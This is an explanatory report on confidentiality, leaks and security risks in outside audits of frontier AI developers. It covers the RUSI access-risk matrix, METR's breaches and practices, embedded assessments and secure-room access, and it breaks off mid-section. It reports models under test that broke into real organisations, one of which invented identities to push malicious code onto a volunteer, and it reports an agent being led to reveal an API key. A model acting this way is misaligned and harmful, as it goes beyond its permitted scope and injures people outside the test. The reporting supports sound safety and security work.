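Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. EY, one of the four largest accountancy firms, audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services. FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, an AI governance company, audited Wikipedia.

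Article 42 requires the platform to explain its redactions only to regulators, and it gives the auditor no right to comment on them. A reader of a redacted platform audit may therefore know less about how much the redactions matter than a reader of METR's reviews. Europe could easily have auditors add a statement summarizing the redactions to the public version. Regulators, who hold the full text, could check whether the statement was true.

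Some critics are more worried about what the audits measure than about what platforms remove from the published reports. The internet law scholar Daphne Keller argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that the need to satisfy auditors pushes platforms towards decisions that are easy to standardise and count. A platform might, for example, record how quickly it answers complaints but not whether it answers them well. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the few* (2021), when the Act was only a proposal, that auditors might become too close to the platforms that pay them. Publishing every audit in full would not solve either problem, but it would make both easier to spot, since readers could see which tests the auditor had chosen and how thoroughly it had questioned the platform.

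### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidentiality rules also bind the employees auditors want to question. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged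 open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts of Korbak's case could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an auditor can still send a document that the auditor has no right to see, or send it through an insecure channel. A company can also enforce a rule against a critic that it ignores when other people break it. The public accounts do not settle what Korbak told METR, whether OpenAI's agreement with METR covered it, or how the company had treated similar cases, and an outsider would need to know all three to judge the case.

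METR's *Updates* lists a study from 22 October in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new ones. METR published the study less than two weeks after OpenAI announced the dismissals. This suggests that the company was still willing to let outsiders report its faults, but it gives little indication of whether its staff still felt free to mention them.

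### Whether secrecy rules discourage staff from speaking

An employee who tells an auditor about a problem may lose their job, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. If the rules are vague, a cautious employee will keep quiet even about things the company would have been happy to share. One disputed case can discourage other employees from speaking, whether or not the dismissals were fair, because they don't know exactly what the three dismissed employees did and so can't be sure how to avoid doing the same.

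The direct evidence is limited. The fears in the researchers' letter come from people in dispute with their former employer, and the letter doesn't measure whether staff actually stay silent. A better test would ask staff anonymously, before and after such an event, whether they would report a concern to an outside auditor. Auditors could also record how many employees declined an interview or asked to have a manager present.

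Staff who feel free to speak are especially useful when they disagree with the auditor's likely conclusion or with each other. Brinsa reports that during METR's work at Anthropic, one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. The staff as a whole had no consensus about how much AI had contributed. If METR had heard only from people with the official view, it would have had less reason for caution.

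Anthropic's October terms are more sensible than a general duty of secrecy would be. The company lists what its staff must not share with METR's embedded team, and 春夏冬 reports that it encourages them to discuss everything else as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Checking a short list of forbidden subjects is much easier for an employee than guessing what a manager would approve. The list would protect staff better if the company also promised not to punish honest mistakes and let someone independent review any dismissal involving contact with an auditor. Employees who speak in confidence also need to know that the auditor will write up their remarks so that the company can't recognise them when it reviews the draft.

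## How audit access leads to leaks and breaches

A contract can control what an auditor publishes, but confidential information can also get out through carelessness, betrayal or theft. The harm depends largely on what information the auditor held. METR (2026) sorts its data by sensitivity. The most sensitive category covers how companies design and train their models, when they plan to release them, and what has gone wrong inside the companies. The next covers the outputs of private models and the keys used to access them.

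### Six ways information escapes

Auditors can leak confidential information just by talking carelessly. An auditor who tells a friend that they will be testing a new model all March has revealed its likely release date, perhaps without realising it was a secret.

Auditors may leak information deliberately for very different reasons. One might sell a training method to a rival company, while another might give a journalist evidence of a danger that the developer is hiding. A non-disclosure agreement lets the company sue either of them, but a court cannot make the information secret again.

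Someone who steals an auditor's password or API key (a code that lets a program use a model) can access the company's systems as if they were the auditor. A company's suppliers may also be easier to attack than the company itself. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole the digital tokens that a sales chatbot called Drift used to reach its customers' records, then used them to copy large volumes of the customers' data. Attackers could reach a developer through an auditor in the same way.

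Information can leak without a break-in if the system holding it is open to the public. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that one of Anthropic's contractors had left a publicly readable folder containing guidance on which websites to use when fine-tuning Anthropic's models.

Access may also outlast the audit. If nobody closes an auditor's account when the work ends, a thief can use it months later, when the auditor has stopped checking it. Hurel and colleagues give the open folder as their example, but it fits better under exposed systems. They cite no case of someone misusing an auditor's forgotten account.

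The last route is to copy a model through its outputs, a technique known as distillation. The copier asks the model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Auditors also ask a great many questions, so copying can look like testing. Grey-box access makes distillation easier because the copier also sees the probabilities behind each answer, which contain more information than the answer alone.

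### The taskforce's risk categories

Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It sorts the security risks of outside access into seven categories:

1. **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by distillation.
2. **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the company trained the model to build a similar one.
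3. **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by removing its safeguards.
4. **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without altering the model.
5. **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive information by mistake.
6. **Credential compromise:** someone obtains an auditor's passwords or keys.
7. **Access persistence:** an auditor's access stays open after it should have ended, and someone exploits it.

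The report adds weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

These categories are more useful to a security team than to a company worried about gossip. An auditor who describes a training method to a rival falls under capability reconstruction, but the list has no obvious category for one who deliberately reveals a release date or an embarrassing incident.

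The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much outsiders can demand to see, although the report argues against blanket restrictions on access.

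Hurel and colleagues write that "some of the threats are hypothetical", and that it is hard to tell which ones research or experience has confirmed. Their examples do not necessarily come from audits. The chatbot, the folder and DeepSeek all show that information can be exposed in these ways, but not that auditors often cause it.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

The report's main tool is the Access–Risk Matrix, a table rating how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A dash means the taskforce gave no rating.

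| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Its internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Its internals, with power to change them | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
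| Its settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

"High" means an attack would be much harder without this access. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main means of attack, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly.

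Changing a model's internals is rated the riskiest kind of access. Querying a model is rated among the least risky overall, despite its high rating for safety bypass. That high rating matters less for a model already on sale, because any customer can try to get past its safeguards.

Audits also create new confidential information. Test results are rated high for accidental exposure, and an auditor's list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker. A leak of that list can harm a company even if it only let the auditor query its model.

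The ratings don't measure how often each kind of incident happens or how much damage it does. Access to a model's answers is rated high for safety bypass and read access to its internals is rated high for theft, but a jailbreak that the company can fix in a week is a much smaller loss than a stolen model. Adding up a row therefore doesn't give the risk of an audit. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them.

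The matrix could easily be revised to rate the risk of credential compromise from access to connected tools. It leaves that combination unrated, although an earlier table in the report lists login tokens as part of this access and credential compromise as one of its risks.

### The incident record

Other evidence has to come from incidents. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies, describes several that involved no auditor. The table below combines these with cases from the RUSI report and from 2026.

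| Incident | What happened | Was an auditor involved? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal messages, 2023 | A hacker reportedly broke into the company's messaging system | No |
| Meta's LLaMA model, 2023 | The weights appeared online after Meta had shared them with outside researchers | Possibly |
| Google's trade secrets, 2025 | US prosecutors charged a former employee with stealing them | No |
| OpenAI's models, 2025 | OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation | No |
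| Anthropic's fine-tuning guidance, 2025 | A contractor left a folder open | No |
| Anthropic's plans and code, March 2026 | The company exposed news of an unreleased model, and later the source code of Claude Code | No |
| METR's model credits, March 2026 | An attacker stole an API key | Yes |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Outsiders used the model without permission | Unclear |
| METR's evaluation data, May 2026 | A fault left sensitive data within reach | Yes |
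| Irregular's tests, spring 2026 | Models under test broke into outside companies | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026 | Models under test targeted outside people and organisations | A government evaluator |

### LLaMA

The LLaMA case comes closest to the leak companies fear. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the model's software and weights. Someone then published the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

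Hurel and colleagues class the posting of Meta's model weights as accidental exposure and blame a mixture of human and technical errors. Meta didn't mean to publish the weights, but whoever posted them may well have done so deliberately. It was a leak if that person was an approved researcher, and a security breach if a thief took the files from a researcher's computer.

The Meta case is a poor guide to a modern audit because Meta handed over complete copies of the model's weights and had no way to take them back. Most auditors can only query a model on the company's own servers, so they never hold the weights.

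### The attacks on METR

METR's two incidents show how an established auditor can fail. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server protected by an AI-written app. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check, and for several days anyone on the internet could reach the agents.

An attacker got one of the agents to reveal an API key and, over the next three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. That figure is what the credits would have cost METR if the developer had not provided them for free.

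METR gives three reasons why so much went missing unnoticed. Its staff were accustomed to heavy use and strange errors, because large evaluations produce both. Its dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding the rate limit. And the credits were free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone and no way to cap the spending. The same weaknesses could hide distillation, because a thief using a stolen key to copy a private model would also produce weeks of heavy use that looked like testing.

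The damage was limited because the researcher whose server was attacked had no access to sensitive material. The attacker gained free access to models that anyone could pay to use.

In May, attackers targeted METR. They tried stolen passwords, sent staff deceptive messages and searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, using AI agents for much of the work. METR thinks the attackers wanted money and may have been looking for access to frontier models.

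At about the same time, METR made two mistakes of its own. A tool on its public website had a bug that could have let an outsider read unpublished data. Someone had also accidentally put outputs from models that METR classes as sensitive into the tool's database, which was not supposed to hold anything sensitive. Neither mistake alone would have exposed the sensitive data.

An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had already tried the same tool in passing. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug, and thinks it highly unlikely that they took the data, since they would also have had to find the right records without triggering an error. METR had switched the tool off for a few days during its first response to the attack, then switched it back on without noticing the bug.

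METR worked with outside security consultants and its conclusion is plausible, but outsiders have to take its word, much as they have to take a developer's word when there is no audit. Before publishing its account, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor changes to the wording.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company gave access to about a dozen launch partners and around 40 other organisations. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), a small group from a private online forum was using the model on the day it was announced.

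One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had some access through that job. The group also had information about Anthropic's other models that had leaked in an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. The group used the access and the leaked information to guess where Anthropic had put the new model.

The group then used Mythos regularly for about two weeks, until Bloomberg reported it. Its members said they were just curious, and they showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration to prove they had access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond one supplier's systems.

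techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes the member's job as contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The contractor may have been an auditor who tested the models for dangerous abilities, or may have rated chatbot answers for pay, which few people would call an audit. The distinction matters less for security, because either job would give an outsider a way in.

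In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), security executive David Lindner says a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, and each addition made a leak more likely. Wider access does generally increase the risk, but it doesn't explain this case very well. The group got in through a contractor and a supplier's earlier breach, and no report attributes the leak to any of the approved companies.

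### Tests that harmed other companies

The most damaging audit incidents of 2026 were attacks by the models being tested, not leaks. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, runs exercises in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers. The developers had told the models they had no internet access, but some of the test machines were connected to the internet, and one fictional company shared its name with a real website. A few models went looking for their target and attacked real organisations.

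Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into outside systems. Three organisations were affected. In the worst case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran before the registry removed it.

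OpenAI (2026) says that during a test with Irregular, one of its models mistook a real website for the fictional target and exploited it. Meta and Google later confirmed similar break-ins.

The companies describe the cause a little differently. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's spokesperson, who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and accepted that either company could have caught it by checking the connections or watching the tests as they ran. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario.

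Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its clients' systems or leaked their data. If that is right, its clients' information stayed confidential, but outsiders were still harmed. A non-disclosure agreement protects the developer, but the company whose database a model broke into had signed no agreement and had no say in the test. An assessment of whether audits are safe enough has to include harm to outsiders.

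A similar problem arose at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute had deliberately connected its tests to the internet so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says that models went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 separate actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and in one case it invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting harm and stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the problem.

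OpenAI reports that in these tests its model picked up and used a login token that another company's model had left in public. Rivals' models tested side by side can therefore carry knowledge from one client to another, a risk that auditors usually associate with their own staff.

These risks also arise when developers do the testing themselves. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face from one of OpenAI's own test environments. A developer that stopped using outside testers would still have to run dangerous tests itself. The RUSI matrix is little help here because the taskforce focused on what people do with access and mostly left aside models that misbehave.

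### How the risk grows with the number of auditors

Suppose that each organisation with confidential access has a 2% chance of a leak in any year (an invented figure), and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year among *n* organisations is then 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one organisation, 9.6% for five and 33% for twenty.

A one-in-three chance of a leak sounds like a good reason to keep the circle small. But it treats every leak as equally bad. Suppose that a leak from an auditor with deep access, who might hold training methods or internal test results, does 100 units of damage. A leak from an auditor with shallow access, who might hold only a product's release date, does 1 unit. The expected loss for each group of auditors is their number, multiplied by the chance of a leak and the damage it does:

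| Auditors | Chance of at least one leak | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with deep access | 33% | 20 × 0.02 × 100 = 40 |
| 3 with deep access, 17 with shallow | 33% | (3 × 0.02 × 100) + (17 × 0.02 × 1) = 6.3 |

The chance of a leak is the same, but the expected loss falls by more than four-fifths. The three auditors with deep access account for nearly all of the mixed group's expected loss. Doubling the number of auditors with shallow access to 34 would raise that loss only from 6.3 to 6.7.

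So widening participation need not be very dangerous if the company gives new auditors only shallow access. This suits affected people and community groups, who can do most of their work without seeing secrets. It suits academics and non-profits who want to study a model's internals less well, because they need deeper access, and each of them adds 2 units of expected loss, compared with 0.02 for an auditor with shallow access.

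The risk of a leak also depends on how long access lasts. If an auditor has access for three weeks and keeps nothing afterwards, a 2% yearly risk falls to about 0.12%. Twenty such auditors would have a 2.3% chance of at least one leak, compared with 33% if each had access for a full year. This reduction disappears if their accounts stay open or they keep copies of what they saw.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

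Leaks are not fully independent. The Mercor breach made the Mythos breach easier, and attackers who fail to break into one evaluator's systems may try the same methods on another's.

Auditors may also share a weak point. Suppose all twenty deep-access auditors store their material with one hosting company, and the only danger is a 2% chance of a break-in there. The chance of any leak falls from 33% to 2%, but a single break-in exposes everything. If each auditor holds a different secret worth 100 units, the expected loss is still 40, but it now comes from a 2% chance of losing 2,000. Many companies would find one loss of that size worse than a series of smaller ones, since it might ruin them.

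If all twenty auditors hold the same secret, it is safer to keep it in one place, unless the host becomes so attractive to thieves that its risk rises a great deal. Because a secret can only get out once, the expected loss would be about 33 instead of 40 with twenty separate auditors, and only 2 with the shared host.

Irregular's case shows the opposite problem, in which one auditor serves many companies. The calculation counts Irregular as one organisation, but its mistake affected tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Constantin (2026) observes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that one fault at one supplier largely explained what had looked like four companies losing control of four models. If the fault had exposed the clients' secrets instead of leading to attacks on outsiders, four developers might have lost their secrets at once.

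The assumption that all auditors carry equal risk is no better. Suppose one of the twenty auditors has a 20% chance of a leak and the other nineteen have a 1% chance each. The chance of at least one leak is 34%, almost the same as before, but one auditor now accounts for about half of the expected leaks. Reducing that auditor's chance to 1% would cut the overall chance to 18%. A company that knew which auditor was weak would reduce its risk far more by helping them than by excluding several careful ones.

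It isn't obvious which auditors are most vulnerable to a breach. A small campaign group probably has no security staff, while METR keeps its sensitive data behind internal barriers and has hired a security lead. But thieves have little reason to attack the campaign group, and METR attracted them, apparently because it might have had access to frontier models. More determined attackers may partly offset METR's better defences. The risk also depends on whether an auditor gives access to two staff members or two hundred.

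### Auditors compared with staff and suppliers

Companies lose secrets in ways that don't involve auditors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging system. It also cites Anthropic's mistakes of March 2026, when the company exposed news of Mythos Preview before it was ready to announce it, and then the source code of Claude Code. A former Google employee allegedly took information of a kind few auditors see, about the hardware and software in the data centres where Google trains its models.

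Suppliers and contractors account for the open folder and, directly or through the Mercor breach, for the use of Mythos. Like auditors, they work outside the company but hold some of its information or keys. However, a company can refuse an audit, while it can hardly operate without suppliers and contractors. A developer that shares its training data with contractors but tells auditors that outside access is too dangerous should therefore explain why it treats them differently.

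None of the incidents in the table clearly shows an auditor breaking a promise of confidentiality by giving a developer's secrets to an outsider. The LLaMA leak comes closest, but nobody has established who posted the weights. The METR incidents cost some credits and put sensitive data at risk, and the Irregular incidents harmed other people.

This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that auditors are safer than employees, because far fewer auditors have had deep access and they have had it for less time.

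How much risk an auditor adds also depends on the attacker. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading companies' security could stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff but not a well-resourced government. A government that can break into the developer directly has less need to go through an auditor, while a criminal gang that can't may look for an easier way in. An auditor with weaker defences than the developer therefore adds more risk from criminals than from governments. If the auditor's defences match the developer's, it adds much less risk from either.

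### What missing reports hide

The calculation uses a rate of 2%, but nobody knows the true rate. Estimating it would require knowing how many auditors have had confidential access, for how long, and how many of them leaked something. Hurel and colleagues note that disclosure of incidents is limited and that there is no comprehensive system for reporting them publicly.

Even a perfect record would have to be long to show that the risk of a leak is low. Suppose 25 auditors each had confidential access for two years, or 50 auditor-years in total, without a leak. If the true risk were 2% per auditor per year, a clean record would still occur by luck about 36% of the time. Researchers would need about 150 leak-free auditor-years to say with 95% confidence that the risk was below 2%.

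The record of incidents is incomplete, as the Irregular case shows. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company would not say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. Google confirmed its own case six weeks later, although according to Constantin, Irregular had told the relevant developers in late July. A count made in August would have missed Google, one of the four companies known to have been affected.

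Irregular says it waited to publish its own account until after its clients' announcements, out of respect for their processes. Clients would expect that discretion from an auditor, but such confidentiality can also delay public knowledge of the auditor's own mistakes.

Some incidents go unreported because nobody notices them. Anthropic found its three incidents only after the Hugging Face incident prompted it to search old test records, and the two affected organisations it had reached by then had not detected the break-ins. A leak can be even harder to notice, because copying a document leaves the original in place. If a rival company suddenly improves its training methods, the developer may never learn whether the rival worked out the improvement itself or took it from leaked notes.

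Without better reports, nobody can say whether auditors leak more often per person than employees do, whether non-profits are riskier than commercial auditors, or which precautions work. So neither supporters nor opponents of wider access can show how risky auditors are.

Voluntary reporting further skews this record. METR appears in it twice because it published a detailed account of two near misses, including its own embarrassing errors. An auditor with worse security would not appear if it had failed to notice its incidents or chosen not to report them. A company using the record to find the safest auditor might therefore pick the one that discloses the least.

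## Ways to protect information while auditors work

Safeguards differ in which kinds of leak they block. A locked room, for example, stops auditors from taking files away, but they still remember what they read. Nobody can rank safeguards by how many leaks they have prevented, because nobody knows how often auditors leak.

Hurel and colleagues divide safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and make the developer, the auditor or both responsible for each. They start from established principles of computer security. Each person should have only the permissions and information their task requires, receive as little data as possible, and lose access on a set date. Both sides should plan as if an attacker had already got in. Protection should be proportionate, so someone who only queries a model doesn't face the same checks as someone who handles its weights.

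Duties depend on who controls what. The developer runs the servers that hold the model, so only it can limit an auditor's account, watch it for odd behaviour and close it. The auditor manages its own staff, laptops and notes. The two must agree on the scope of the tests and on whom to call if something goes wrong. Shared duties are easy to neglect because each side can assume the other is checking, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that Irregular's tests were online. The contract should therefore name the person who must confirm each shared safeguard before work begins.

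### Contracts and background checks

A non-disclosure agreement costs a company little and can make auditors more careful, but the public may learn less as a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Financial penalties deter leaks only by people who have something to lose. If a campaign group with $200,000 in the bank signs a contract with a $10 million penalty, the company could recover at most $200,000 after a leak. The other $9.8 million adds little protection, but it may deter a careful group from signing. A fairer contract would cap the penalty for honest mistakes and keep the large penalty for deliberate disclosure.

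Background checks, which are meant to keep out people likely to steal or sell secrets, work poorly if such people are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates would sell secrets, and a check flags half of them and 2% of everyone else. It would catch five sellers and wrongly flag about 200 others. It would also miss careless people and those who decide to leak only after seeing something alarming.

Background checks on auditors can exclude the people an audit most needs. An audit of software like COMPAS, which scores defendants, would benefit from including people it has scored, but many of them would fail a criminal record check. They could still help choose the audit's questions and judge its results without seeing confidential information.

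An auditor might also take one company's secrets to a job at another. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure of conflicts of interest and for cool-off periods, which usually make people wait before they take certain jobs. Waiting helps because secrets about training methods lose value as methods change. But it also makes auditing less attractive to researchers who may later want to work for a developer.

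### How METR limits what its own staff know

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to an account of its practice that it published in February 2026. The levels range from public to "internally siloed", which most METR staff can't see. They cover unreleased models as well as METR's relationships with companies, its policy work and its funding. Staff put the level at the start of the names of documents and chat channels, so nobody has to remember it. They cannot share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

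At METR, each evaluation of an unreleased model has its own closed team. Only team members can query the model or read its answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's analysis code. They give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab", even when both speakers know which company it is. The codenames help hide the developer's identity if someone overhears a conversation, but they help much less if someone steals the transcripts, since the model's answers may reveal who built it.

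New METR staff have one-to-one training in which a colleague asks them awkward questions they might hear at a party or from a journalist. Practice is useful because an honest "no" can give a secret away. If a journalist asks whether METR is testing models from each of four companies, and the researcher says "no" three times and then "I can't comment", the journalist can infer that METR is testing the fourth company's models. METR also warns staff about calendar entries that appear on meeting-room screens, rooms with thin walls, and betting on public prediction markets about things they know from work.

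METR staff report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel. METR logs slips and near misses, reviews each one, and praises people who handle secrets carefully. A log like this works only if people can admit mistakes without fear. If auditors published yearly totals from such logs, without the details, outsiders would have better evidence of how often secrets nearly leak.

METR backs up these habits with technical controls. Staff log in with authentication that helps protect accounts if passwords are stolen, most services accept only approved devices, and software checks for signs that someone has taken over an account. Outside experts advise METR on security, and it commissions or runs security tests at least once a year. METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside accountant examines whether an organisation's controls are well designed on a particular date. A Type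 II report also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

METR's restrictions on who could see sensitive material kept it out of a thief's reach that March, but in May METR still found some sensitive material in the wrong database.

Closed teams also make it harder to catch errors. If only three people can read a model's answers, no one else can point out that they have misread them. The public loses out too, because some of the best-informed people have to be unusually guarded in public debate. METR tells its staff to base comments about AI companies on public information and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to some ability. This is sensible, because a casual remark could reveal what an unreleased model can do.

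### Expiring credentials and isolated tests

Passwords and keys that expire when an audit ends protect against forgotten accounts. They are cheap, but they don't stop a thief who acts during the audit. They can also prevent an auditor from checking later whether the company has fixed a fault, unless the contract provides for a return visit.

Expiry dates do nothing about a model that leaves its test environment. After models under test by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had acted against outside organisations, OpenAI announced on 4 August 2026 that it would review its approach to outside testing. It did not publish finished rules. The review was to cover:

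- how to identify the riskier tests and agree on their scope
- when to allow internet access or weaker safeguards
- what to expect of evaluators on isolation, credentials and monitoring
- when to stop a test, and whom to tell if something goes wrong

OpenAI said it wanted to preserve rigorous independent evaluation, and promised to discuss shared standards with evaluators, government institutes and other developers.

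Both evaluators accepted that their testing had to change. Irregular paused the tests, told OpenAI that it had added safeguards, and began a white paper on how to contain such tests. AISI had told the models which networks to attack but not how they were allowed to use the internet, and it thinks this may have contributed to the incident. According to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI planned to tighten controls on internet access, add real-time monitoring, and review how it designs tests and words its instructions. On 1 October, it published an update on the changes it had made and the work that remained.

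Real-time monitoring could make a large difference. AISI's evaluation began on 25 July, but its security team did not notice the unusual data transfers until 28 July.

Cutting off internet access is a safeguard that interferes more with the audit because it makes the test less realistic. A model that fails because it can't download tools might succeed with them, so an isolated test could make it look safer than it is. One compromise is to give the model stored copies of the websites it is likely to need, but the auditor would have to guess which sites those are.

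### Working on company premises

A developer can also keep its information on site and have auditors work there. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles gave developers time to fix problems before publication and allowed them to request redactions. In November, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

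Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes the conditions of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read selected internal evaluations. They work in OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI must approve each staff member and may screen them for security or confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest.

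These rules make it much harder to copy or lose files, but they also make the auditors dependent on the company they are auditing. OpenAI decides whether Transluce can see more than the two agreed at the start. Whoever manages a computer can usually monitor it, so auditors on borrowed devices may reveal which problems they are looking for. Transluce did secure the right to use some of its own tools. It will also publish which access requests OpenAI granted or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

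Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme. She said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

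Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it establishes the fact independently or the company confirms it in a formal statement. This guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence from its own staff. Apollo can tell readers if the company refuses to confirm something.

NPR also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list.

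OpenAI has a reasonable case for withholding some messages. A company's Slack contains personal matters and secrets unrelated to the audit, so one stolen account with access to everything could do great damage. This risk justifies limiting which channels auditors can read, but not excluding them all. Auditors studying a training run, for example, could see the channels where engineers discuss it. The rule about employees is harder to justify, because the person with the most worrying information may be the least willing to have a manager told about the conversation.

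### Secure rooms and remote questions

In a secure research environment, auditors study material on a controlled computer and take away only results that someone has checked. A public body or university could run the environment, so neither the company nor the auditor would have to trust the other's computers. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) cites a proposal by UK digital regulators for a "third-party sandbox", where companies would share algorithms for outsiders to analyse.

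The checks on results are slow but necessary, since a result can contain a secret. The average salary of a group of 500 people is harmless, but the average for a group of one is that person's salary. Auditors can also memorise a short secret, such as a release date, so a secure room is better at protecting things that nobody could memorise, such as a million customer records or a model's weights.

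Remote-query software lets auditors study data without seeing it. They send a question, the software runs it on the company's computers, and they receive only the answer. Outside auditors used this method to study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion, in work published in 2024. The method still depends on the company's honesty, because the company could load a set of records chosen to make it look good. It also prevents auditors from seeing the unusual individual cases that often help them decide what to ask next.

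An answer can still reveal one person's information. If a company releases the number of rejected applicants before and after one person applies, anyone can work out that person's result. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to answers. Adding or removing one person's record can then change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most *e* to the power ε (epsilon). The data holder chooses ε, called the privacy budget. At ε = 0.05 the factor is 1.05, so an answer reveals almost nothing about any one person. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees very little privacy.

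To protect a count, the software typically adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, the count is off by 20 on average. That hardly matters if a lender rejected 5,000 people from some group, but if it rejected 50, the error is 40%. Auditors can't average out the noise by repeating a query, because each answer uses some of the privacy budget, and ten answers at ε = 0.05 use 0.5 in total.

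### How protected data changed the results of an audit

Zaccour and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, measured how much such protections distort an audit. They simulated a simple task, in which an auditor checks whether a yes-or-no prediction treats two racial groups differently. They compared three kinds of access:

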